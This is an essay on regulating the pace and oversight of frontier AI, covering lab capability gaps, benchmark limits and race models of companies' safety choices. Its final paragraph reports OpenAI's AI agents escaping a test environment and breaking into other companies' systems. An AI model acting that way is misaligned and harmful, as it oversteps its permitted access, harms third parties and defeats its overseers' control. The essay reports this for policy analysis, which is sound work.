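# Regulating the Pace and Oversight of Frontier AI, With Close Rivals or One Clear Leader

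## The leading AI developers and how close they are

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI systems. These are large models that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Only a handful of companies are frontier developers, meaning that they train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The American ones are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI (Grok). A few Chinese companies are not far behind.

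Lawmakers, researchers and some of the leading AI companies have proposed rules that would slow the companies' development of AI or let outsiders see what their models can do. How well either kind of rule would work depends partly on how close the companies are to each other. A company that slows down alone may be overtaken by a rival a few weeks behind, but a company far ahead may lose nothing by slowing down.

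A company first trains a frontier model, which takes large data centers and usually months. Its staff use the model to write code, run experiments and help build the next model, and this internal use can start well before release and continue after it. The company then releases the model, often in steps. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organizations got access on the first day and paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has a page on the model, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, which dates the launch to September 3, 2026 and the end of the training data to April 30. Outsiders can't tell from these dates how much of the four months between them OpenAI spent using the finished model internally.

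### Pace, oversight and the capability gap

Pace is how fast the most capable models improve, whether or not anyone outside the companies developing them can use them. It differs from how often companies release models. A company could train a stronger model every two months but release only one a year, or it could release frequent small updates while its best model hardly improves.

Oversight is the ability of people outside a company to learn what its models can do and to require changes. It can increase without changing the pace of development. For example, a law that makes companies publish their test results might not slow development.

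The capability gap is how far one developer is ahead of the next, measured in months of progress where the evidence allows. Safety measures often delay development, so measuring the gap in months makes it easy to compare with the length of a delay. Developers are close rivals if the gap between them is shorter than a serious safety delay. A developer is a clear leader if it could accept such a delay and still be ahead.

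No agreed threshold separates close rivals from a clear leader. The distinction depends on how long a company would delay for safety work, and nobody has settled how long a serious delay is. A company two months ahead is a clear leader if six weeks of extra testing is enough, but it has close rivals if the work takes half a year.

### Standings in autumn 2026

Two organizations each rank most of these companies on a single scale. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests in the current version of its Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science, and a general category of factual and reasoning questions. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many public benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index.

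On November 17, 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second on its Intelligence Index (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points on GPT-6 Astra, which scores 57 on the current index, so its score is about 62. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60 and Anthropic's second model, Claude Opus 5.5, had 59. On November 18, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, a small improvement on Carbon. Google therefore ranks third among developers, two points or less behind OpenAI.

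The comparable figures for Meta and SpaceXAI are a little older. Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 48 on the September version of the index, five points behind the two leaders. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) put SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 at 54, six points behind first place. The table gives the American developers' best scores at four dates. Scores can be compared only within a row, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests between those dates.

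| 2026 | First place | Next American developers |
|---|---|---|
| January | OpenAI 50 | Anthropic 49, Google 48 |
| July | Anthropic 60 | OpenAI 59, SpaceXAI 54, Meta 51 |
| September | Anthropic and OpenAI 53 | Meta 48 |
| November | Anthropic | OpenAI about 62, Google 60 |

First place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index passed from one company to another at least three times in the first half of the year. OpenAI led by one point in January, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. Anthropic took the lead in February with Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. *Gemini Takes the Lead* records that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then moved into first place. By June 9 Anthropic was first again with Claude Fable 5, which started four points ahead. By mid-July, after four launches by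 other companies in eight days, its lead was one point. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied it at about 40% of the cost per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

A single ranking is limited evidence of a developer's standing, because positions can change within months. Google led in February. In July, six developers, two of them Chinese, had a model above 50 on the index, and Google was not among them. By November, Google was third.

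Earlier leads were sometimes longer. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch's index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. These figures are for single models, and a company's lead can last longer because the company stays in front when it replaces its own top model. Even so, the only year-long lead on record came when far fewer competitors were near the top.

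### From scores to months

A lead in index points does not translate directly into a lead in time. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 when Artificial Analysis (2026) first ranked it in June, 60 in July and 50 in September. Harder tests account for much of that fall, but the gaps between models also changed. GPT-5.6 Sol was one point behind Fable 5 in July and three points behind on the September version of the index.

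One way around this is to use dates. Take the score of the company that is behind, and look up when the leading company first reached it. Epoch's table of scores and release dates allows this up to the middle of 2026:

- Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on February 19 with a score of 155.1. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released slightly stronger models two weeks before.
- Meta released Muse Spark on April 8 with 154.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 154.7 in December, four months earlier.
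- xAI released Grok 4.3 Beta on April 17 with 148.9. OpenAI's GPT-5 had passed that level the previous August, more than eight months earlier.

The same method gives a rough estimate of the gap in November. OpenAI gained five points on the Artificial Analysis index between early September and mid-November, or about two points a month. At that rate, Google's two-point deficit amounts to about a month. The estimate assumes that gaining a point near 60 takes as much work as gaining one near 57, which nobody has shown.

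A second method uses task length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

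If task length doubles every 3.6 months, a rival with the shorter task length needs one doubling period for each doubling that separates it from the leader. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, so:

lead in months = 3.6 × log₂(leader's task length ÷ rival's task length)

Large differences in what two models can do translate into fairly short leads in time. If the leader's best model manages 27-hour tasks and task length doubles every 3.6 months, a rival at 18 hours is behind by a factor of 1.5, which is 0.58 doublings, or about 2.1 months. A rival at 6 hours 45 minutes is behind by a factor of 4, which is two doublings, or 7.2 months. A lead of a full year would take a factor of about 10.

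The length of a lead in months depends on the doubling time as much as on the ratio. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the rate from 2019 through 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year. At that rate, a ratio of 4 meant a lead of more than twelve months. Doubling is now faster, so rivals also gain more during a pause. If a developer stops for six months today, its rivals have time to increase the length of the tasks their models can complete a little more than threefold, whereas at the older rate they would not quite have doubled it.

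Measurement error is a bigger problem. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By the formula, the two ends of that interval are 13 months apart, longer than any lead since GPT-4's. The older task set had few very long tasks, and the best models were close to exhausting it. METR's newer tasks should help. Two models tested on the same tasks also share some of the error, so the ratio between their time horizons is probably better known than either horizon alone. Even so, the remaining error could easily exceed a two-month lead.

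The formula also assumes that the rival improves at the average rate, but real companies improve in jumps. Claude Opus 4.5 managed tasks of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, managed tasks of about twelve. That increase would take four and a half months at the current rate, so a single release can open or close a gap between companies.

Finally, the doubling time is based mostly on software tasks. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI capabilities and found one mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can use the results to train their models. Progress may be slower in work that is harder to check, in which case the same ratio would mean a gap of more months.

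### Why public rankings can mislead

The ranking of the leading companies depends on the task. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall on Epoch's index, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but that Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on the software engineering tests alone. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own 206 tasks, drawn from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, but called it bad at software engineering. Nine days earlier, Artificial Analysis had ranked Fable 5.2 first. It also found GPT-6.2 Astra better than Fable 5.2 at robotics and building 3D scenes, but no better than its own predecessor as a coding agent. For regulation, coding probably deserves more weight than the overall ranking, since a company can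 use a strong coding model to speed up its own research.

A high rank is also weaker evidence of practical ability than it seems. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

A company's released product can also differ from its best model. Claude Fable 5 came with safeguards that block some requests or hand them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how testers had to choose between counting a blocked request as a failure and accepting the older model's answer. Artificial Analysis accepted the older model's answers, on roughly 8% of tasks, so its published score partly reflects a weaker model. Anthropic did not release another model, Claude Mythos 5, to the public, so independent testers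 could not evaluate it.

Release habits also distort the dates. Suppose two companies finish equally strong models on the same day, and one releases its model at once while the other tests for three months. A public ranking will make the more cautious company look three months behind. A company that keeps its best model for internal use can look like a close rival when it is a clear leader.

Outsiders can correct for this only if a company gives them access, and even then they may not be free to publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up research inside the company, with much more access than outside testers normally get. It reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.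 Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." If so, some of the evidence that would show a regulator how far ahead Anthropic is would also help its rivals catch up.

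## Why close rivals go faster than they would jointly choose

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are probably no more than a few months apart, so any of them could lose its place by stopping for serious safety work. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to get (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) had already described this situation as a collective action problem, in which companies may all prefer to take more care but competition rewards each of them for moving faster.

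In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) compares how fast competing companies go with how fast they would go under a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competing developer at once. In his main example, three competing companies get through the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the three together, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%.

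### What a month of delay is worth

The dangerous stretch, which Gan calls the takeoff period, starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. During this period, each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. At full speed that share is 50%, with another 5% for safety research and the rest for serving customers. Each company's computing power doubles every six months whatever it chooses, so halving the share for capabilities from 50% to 25% lengthens the period from 18 months to only 22.1.

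A catastrophe here is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI that wipes out the value of every company, whichever one caused it. Hazard is the chance per month that this happens, given that it has not happened yet. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe during the period is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

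Delay makes AI safer because safety research continues in the meantime. In Gan's numbers, a year of this research cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%. But a company that develops more slowly also spends more months running each dangerous model, which adds some hazard back. The value of a month is the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers cumulative hazard. At full speed it is about 0.0825. If all three companies took a month longer, cumulative hazard would fall from about 1.39 to 1.30, and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. Each additional month of delay would lower the hazard by less.

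### Where a racing company stops slowing down

Suppose there are N equally advanced companies, and one of them considers finishing a month later than planned. If a month's delay by all N removes hazard V, a month's delay by this company alone removes only V/N, because its development causes one Nth of the industry's hazard. That reduction protects each rival as much as it protects the company, but the company counts only its own benefit.

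The delay hurts the company in two ways. The company gets its payoff a month later, which lowers the payoff's value by the monthly discount rate, r. It also becomes less likely to win the prize, the commercial leadership that one of the companies will end up with. The size of this drop depends on k, which measures how much arriving early improves a company's chance of winning. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^k.

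If N companies are level, each has a 1/N chance of winning, and a company that delays by a month lowers its own chance by about k × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). If the prize makes up a share p of the industry's total value, it is worth Np times the average company's expected value. Multiplying the drop in chance by Np gives the loss as a fraction of the company's expected value, k(N − 1)p/N.

The company stops slowing down when the benefit of another month no longer exceeds the two costs:

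V/N = r + k(N − 1)p/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the threshold:

V = Nr + k(N − 1)p

Under a common rule, every company finishes a month later, so none falls behind the others. The delay removes all of V, and the only loss is r. The companies would therefore keep slowing down until V = r.

Gan's example has three companies, a discount rate of 0.25% a month (3% a year), k = 0.075 and p = 0.5. With this k, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5, so a company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize. The threshold is:

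3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25% a month

A company acting alone would accept a month of delay only if it removed at least 8.25% of the hazard. Under a common rule, that threshold is 0.25%, or 33 times lower. All three companies would therefore jointly accept a month of delay that removed 2% or 5% of the hazard, but none would accept it alone. The contest accounts for 7.5 of the 8.25 points and ordinary impatience for 0.25. The remaining 0.5 arises because each company ignores its rivals' losses.

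### The number of companies

The table shows what happens when Gan changes the number of racing companies and leaves the prize and everything else the same.

| | Threshold (% a month) | Research share of computing power | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two racing | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing | 8.25 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
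| Four racing | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Five racing | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

With more companies, each one causes a smaller part of the total hazard, so it reduces the hazard less by slowing down alone. It also has more rivals who could take the prize. The results for four and five companies are the same because safety research always takes 5% of computing power, which caps capability research at 95%.

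In these figures, a new company doesn't change the industry's total hazard at any given speed. Gan also tries a version in which each new company adds its own hazard. The competitive pressure to go faster is then strongest with three companies, so a fourth could slow each one slightly. Total risk still rises with each added company, from one to five.

It isn't obvious how many companies to count in practice, because real companies aren't exactly level as they are in Gan's model. But with k at 0.075, a company that finished eight months behind the leader would still have more than half the leader's odds of winning. xAI's best model was roughly that far behind in April 2026, so companies well down the rankings could still add to the pressure on those at the top.

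*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a conclusion similar to Gan's from different assumptions. Gan gives each company its own computing power and fixes the share that goes to safety. Here, companies divide a fixed pool of resources and choose how much to put into speed and how much into safety. When more companies divide the pool, they put more of it into speed, which raises the risk of disaster.

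They also find that when the number of companies is below a critical level, a company that builds artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) can expect to gain from it. Above that level, companies race even though they expect to lose on average by succeeding. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, Dziuda explains that a company suffers from a catastrophe even if it stayed out of the race, so it may as well try to win. This could help explain why some AI leaders warn of disaster while investing billions in development. It also gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since they lose less by being careful when a rule binds their rivals too.

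Giving each company more resources always brings the technology sooner, but the effect on safety changes at the same point. With few companies, more resources can make the technology safer, because the companies spend part of them on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make the technology less safe in an industry with few companies.

### One company slowing down alone

Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three companies holds back without a common rule. If it cuts its research share to 0.06%, the best level under a common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction if all three cut to 0.06%. With a milder limit of 10%, one company acting alone achieves only a slightly larger share of the joint reduction. The probability falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three adopt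 the limit.

When one company can no longer win, each of the other two has nearly an even chance of the prize. Both then have more reason to slow down, because they would lose more in a catastrophe, but speed still decides which of them wins. In Gan's model, each one's threshold falls only from 8.25% to about 7.5% a month. If the prize were smaller compared with the rest of each company's value, they would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up. A voluntary promise by all three would not hold, since each could gain by breaking it.

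Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect a single company's example to have more effect. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Rivals can slow down in response in both models, so the models differ mostly in how much rivals slow down. That amount depends on the size of the prize, which nobody knows.

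An experiment gives some evidence on how people react to a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put 338 participants in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

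The data did not support the researchers' predictions that players would take fewer risks when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitudes to risk would matter. A follow-up analysis found instead that players responded to each other. After an opponent's unsafe move, a player's odds of also choosing unsafe were roughly 80% higher, other things equal. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, though this result was statistically weaker.

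Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan this analysis in advance, and people playing for small stakes may behave differently from companies. But if companies copy a rival's caution as readily as its haste, one company's restraint could achieve more than Gan calculates. The companies in his model each choose one research share for the whole period, so none can slow down on condition that the others do.

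### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's inputs are hypothetical. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals in which the AI Futures Project offers them "for the sake of example". Gan sets how quickly safety research lowers the hazard using the project's guess that strict risk limits could reduce the 75% to about 40%.

Gan didn't measure k either. He assumed that racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research, and chose k to produce that share. At that speed the value of a month is 8.25%. Impatience and ignored losses account for only 0.75 percentage points of this, so the contest has to account for the other 7.5. The speed of the race is therefore an assumption of the model. Its result is the comparison with a common rule, and even that depends on the borrowed probabilities.

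The true k could be much smaller. Askell and colleagues concede that being first may bring little advantage in AI, since later companies can benefit from the leader's research and know more about the market when they enter. If k is halved, Gan's three companies take 29.4 months and the probability of catastrophe is 49%. If there is no contest, they take 55 months and the probability is 12%.

How much of the problem the contest explains depends on whether it is removed first. Removing it first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, and a common rule would then lower it to 6%. By this calculation, the contest explains 91% of the gap. If Gan instead starts by making each company count all the losses from its own hazard, the probability falls from 75% to 33%. Removing the contest then lowers it to 6%, which is only 39% of the gap. The contest and the ignored losses reinforce each other, because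 a company that ignores two thirds of the losses needs only a third as much reward to speed up. Policies aimed at either one could have a large effect.

A lower risk of catastrophe shrinks the gap between racing and coordination. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, a common rule reduces that probability to about 4%, and a racing company's threshold is about 7 times the common rule's instead of 33 times. He notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of only 5% to 10%, though those don't assume a full-speed takeoff. Below about 12%, impatience and ignored losses are enough in the model to push companies past the 50% share, even without a contest.

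The case for slowing down also depends on safety research making progress during the delay. If it made none, a slower pace would only expose the world to dangerous models for longer, so the racing companies would not choose it and a common rule would not require it.

Gan's common rule serves the companies. He leaves out what customers gain from better AI and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe. A regulator who counted both might choose a period longer or shorter than 69 months.

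### The case for speed

Han, Pereira and colleagues argue in *To regulate or not* (2019) that regulating a race helps only under some conditions. In their model, teams that ignore safety work s times as fast as careful ones, but have a probability q of losing everything they gained in a setback. If all the teams ignore safety, they finish s times as fast and keep their gains with probability 1 − q. They would be better off if they were all careful only if s(1 − q) is less than 1, which means q has to be above 1 − 1/s.

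An unsafe team wins the whole prize against a safe team and half against another unsafe team. A safe team wins nothing against an unsafe team and half against another safe team. Against an even mix of opponents, an unsafe team therefore wins three times as much as a safe one, before counting its extra speed (s) and its risk (q). Safe behavior spreads only if 3s(1 − q) is less than 1, so q has to be above 1 − 1/(3s).

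If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, teams choose safety without regulation. Below 33%, regulation makes them worse off, because the faster progress is worth the risk. A safety rule helps only between the two thresholds, where each team has a reason to act unsafely even though this harms them all. With more teams, this middle range grows and the range where teams choose safety by themselves disappears. If the prize is very far off, teams can be more cautious than is good for them, because they earn more from their current products than they could expect to gain by winning. Han and colleagues find that encouraging risk can then be the better policy.

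This seems to conflict with Gan's model, in which companies gain from a common rule even when the risk is 25%. Much of the difference comes from how much value each model assumes is lost to delay. Han and colleagues assume that working 1.5 times as fast is worth 50% more. In Gan's model, a common rule adds 51 months, which reduces the value of the outcome by only about 12% at a discount rate of 3% a year.

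In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that the human toll of delay is very large. About 170,000 people die every day, and an AI far more capable than humans might be able to cure most of what kills them. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. If people alive today have 40 years left on average, and successful AI would raise this to 1,400, then launching it immediately would lengthen the average remaining life unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone.

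That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety improves, a delay is often worthwhile. If the initial risk is low, he usually finds it best to launch as soon as possible. If the risk is higher, the best delay is typically a few years, and in many cases he favors moving fast until the AI is ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

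Gan's 51-month delay falls within that range. About 260 million people would die in that time at today's rate. But the delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, which saves more than five billion lives in expectation if the catastrophe would kill everyone. On Gan's main numbers, the delay is therefore justified even by Bostrom's standard of counting only people alive today, though it might not be if the risk of catastrophe were only a few percent.

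Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it mattered more. It could also push development into secret programs and less careful countries. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so progress would be dangerously fast when it ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

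## When rivals can hold back without being forced

Each company in Gan's model chooses its speed only once. Real companies watch each other and can change course, so one may hold back because it expects its rival to do the same. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when that expectation is enough to restrain two profit-maximizing firms without government involvement. Two months earlier, they had asked in *Racing to Ruin* how far rivals would go before stopping for good.

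### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than full speed and doesn't depend on the firms. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays within the safety threshold, the most that safety knowledge can handle. Once it goes further, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk may rise with the distance past the threshold. Two firms at the threshold can avoid all risk by moving at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, and racing means moving at full speed.

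A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate b, which is smaller than a. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at rate a − b. If both pace, profits grow at rate g(a − b). Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(a − b) to each firm's profit growth but exposes both firms to the hazard. If the hazard is smaller than this gain, a pacing arrangement can't last because either firm would abandon it.

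The calculation changes for a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens. If the firm is slightly ahead, it can still slow to speed g and avoid all risk until the rival catches up. But the rival's progress hurts the firm either way, so the firm loses the full a for each unit of progress it gives up. Slowing down while the rival races is worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − g)a.

Both comparisons use the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing forever just as unattractive as the actual, possibly rising hazard does. The table shows the results for two tied firms at the safety threshold, with a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5.

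| Effective hazard | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)a | Above 1.0 | Only pacing |

At a hazard of 0.9, the firms could end up either both pacing or both racing. With the discount rate of 3 that Fudenberg and Koh use, each firm's future is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit if both pace and 0.345 if both race. If a firm slightly ahead slowed down alone until a rival committed to racing caught up, its future would be worth 0.340. So each firm does best by racing if it expects the other to race, even though both would be better off pacing.

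The cutoffs can be high in a fast-growing industry. In January 2026, the newsletter Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had more than doubled since the previous summer. If racing doubled each firm's profits every six months and safety knowledge advanced at half of full speed, the lower cutoff would be about 0.69 a year, or a 50% chance of disaster within a year. Growth like that can't continue forever, and some of it comes from customers adopting models that already exist, so the real cutoff is probably lower. Still, companies could believe the risk is serious and be unable to sustain any restraint.

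Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 and g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and racing forever is no longer stable. Firms whose models are already far beyond what safety knowledge can handle would have to wait a long time for it to catch up, losing growth and facing the hazard meanwhile. They may prefer to keep racing, even at a hazard level where they could have paced themselves if they had done so from the start.

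### Hidden models and the monitoring lag

So far, each firm has been able to see exactly how capable its rival is. In practice there is a monitoring lag, the time between when a company changes speed and when rivals or regulators can detect it. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, by supposing that a model stays hidden inside the company for a fixed time before release. A firm that has promised to pace can then race in secret for that whole time and build a lead of (1 − g)L. Its rival can start racing once it finds out, but never closes the gap.

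In the middle region, pacing survives only if the lag is below a limit. The limit is the lag at which secret racing becomes worth as much as continued pacing. Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives these limits for the same example with a constant hazard:

| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

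These figures use the example's own units of time, in which the profits of two racing firms double every 0.69 units. If that doubling took six months, firms could tolerate a lag of about three weeks at a hazard of 0.6 and about five months at 0.9. The firms in the example are very impatient, and more patient firms could accept longer lags. The tolerable lag is shortest when the hazard is barely high enough to justify restraint.

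Shortening the lag can't make pacing possible below the lower cutoff, and above the upper cutoff pacing can survive any lag. Better monitoring can make restraint possible but can't guarantee it, because both firms racing also remains an equilibrium in this version of the model, however short the lag is. In that equilibrium, neither firm gains by changing its plan alone.

In this version, hidden models bring neither profit nor risk until release. In practice, companies use unreleased models to speed up their own research, which makes secret racing more tempting than it appears in the table. These models can also cause harm before release, as an internal OpenAI model did in July 2026.

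Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator such as METR working inside the company. The evaluator would have to tell rivals how fast the company was moving without revealing how they could match its pace. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment illustrate this difficulty.

### How far the firms go before stopping

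In *Racing to Ruin*, each of two firms decides only when to stop development. It develops at full speed until then and can't start again afterward. The hazard comes from pushing the most advanced technology further, so it disappears once both firms have stopped. Both keep earning from what they have already built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, Fudenberg and Koh can put a floor and a ceiling on how far the technology goes. The floor is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. Up to there, the profit from further progress outweighs the hazard even without competition. The ceiling is the point where a firm would stop if it kept believing, wrongly, that its rival had just frozen its technology. Because the rival is in fact advancing too, the firm overestimates what it will gain from going on, and it stops when even that overestimated gain no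 longer outweighs the hazard.

Each firm stops at the ceiling because it can predict how the other will respond. A firm at that point would want to stop if its rival were no longer racing. The rival knows this, so it can stop, confident that the firm will see this and stop too.

The gap between the floor and ceiling on the technology level depends on how the firms compete. In one example, they compete by cutting their production costs, and the ceiling is 15% above the floor, at 0.588 compared with 0.511. In another, they divide a growing prize according to whose technology is better. When the split is moderately sensitive to technology, the floor is about 1.9 and the ceiling about 3.5, and the hazard nearly doubles, from 0.43 at the floor to 0.80 at the ceiling.

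The ceiling can disappear if firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first falls behind while its rival continues, and the hazard remains until the rival notices. If detection takes long enough on average, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, though there are also equilibria in which both stop. If detection is fast enough, every equilibrium ends in a stop. Each firm would still rather stop second, so they can overshoot the ceiling, but faster detection makes the overshoot smaller.

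Two firms that trust each other completely can avoid endless racing even if each is very slow to notice that the other has stopped. In another example, the hazard is 1 a year (a 63% chance of disaster within a year), the discount rate is 10% a year, and a and b are 0.5 and 0.25. Endless racing is an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. This is partly because the model treats stopping as permanent, so neither firm has to worry that the other will secretly restart.

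### Doubts about the rival

The results are much worse when each firm suspects that the other might never stop. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival is either a rational firm, which would stop after seeing the other stop, or one that keeps racing regardless. The outcome depends on how confident each firm is that its rival is rational.

There are two ways for rational firms to stop. They can do so together on a known date, or one can stop first and wait for the other to notice. A joint stop needs less confidence. If detection takes two years on average in the example above, the results are:

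- **Below about 9% confidence:** Every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- **Between 9% and 17%:** Rational firms may both stop immediately or may both race forever. Neither will go first.
- **Above 17%:** Going first pays if the rival is otherwise likely to hold out, which limits the chance that two rational firms both race forever. At twice the odds that correspond to 17%, that chance is at most a quarter.

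These percentages are low because racing in the example leads to disaster in about a year on average. If the hazard is 0.6 a year instead of 1, the confidence needed to stop first rises to about 38% under the same formulas.

Faster detection can at first make stopping harder. If each firm is only 8% confident in the other and detection takes three years, both can stop on an agreed date. A firm could break the agreement and keep going until it had proof that its rival had stopped, but that would mean risking disaster for three more years. If detection takes one year, the wait is short enough to tempt each firm to keep going until it has proof. Each then waits for the other, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection takes less than about seven months, because a rational rival would soon follow. Below about 5% confidence, no speed of detection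 is enough.

### What the companies said and did in 2026

Remarks by Hassabis and Amodei at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 fit the middle cases in both papers, in which firms would hold back together but none wants to go first. According to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), Hassabis thought he would support a joint pause to give regulation time to catch up and society time to adjust. In a separate session with Amodei, he said that a slightly slower pace might be good but would require some coordination.

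Amodei's doubts about an enforceable deal were mostly about countries. According to a transcript from the World Economic Forum, he said he wished he had the five to ten years that Hassabis expected instead of the one or two he expected himself. When the interviewer said Amodei could just slow down, he replied that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out." The session closed with a remark that more time would be better for the world, which the transcript, produced by speech-recognition software, attributes to Hassabis and Transformer attributes to Amodei.

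If the statements are taken at face value, Amodei trusted Google but not Chinese developers. Fudenberg and Koh's results are mostly for two players, so they don't show what two companies that trust each other would do about a third that neither trusts. The statements are also weak evidence, because a company that intended to keep racing could have made them just as easily.

OpenAI took limited action by pausing its model training. In July its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He later said on a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

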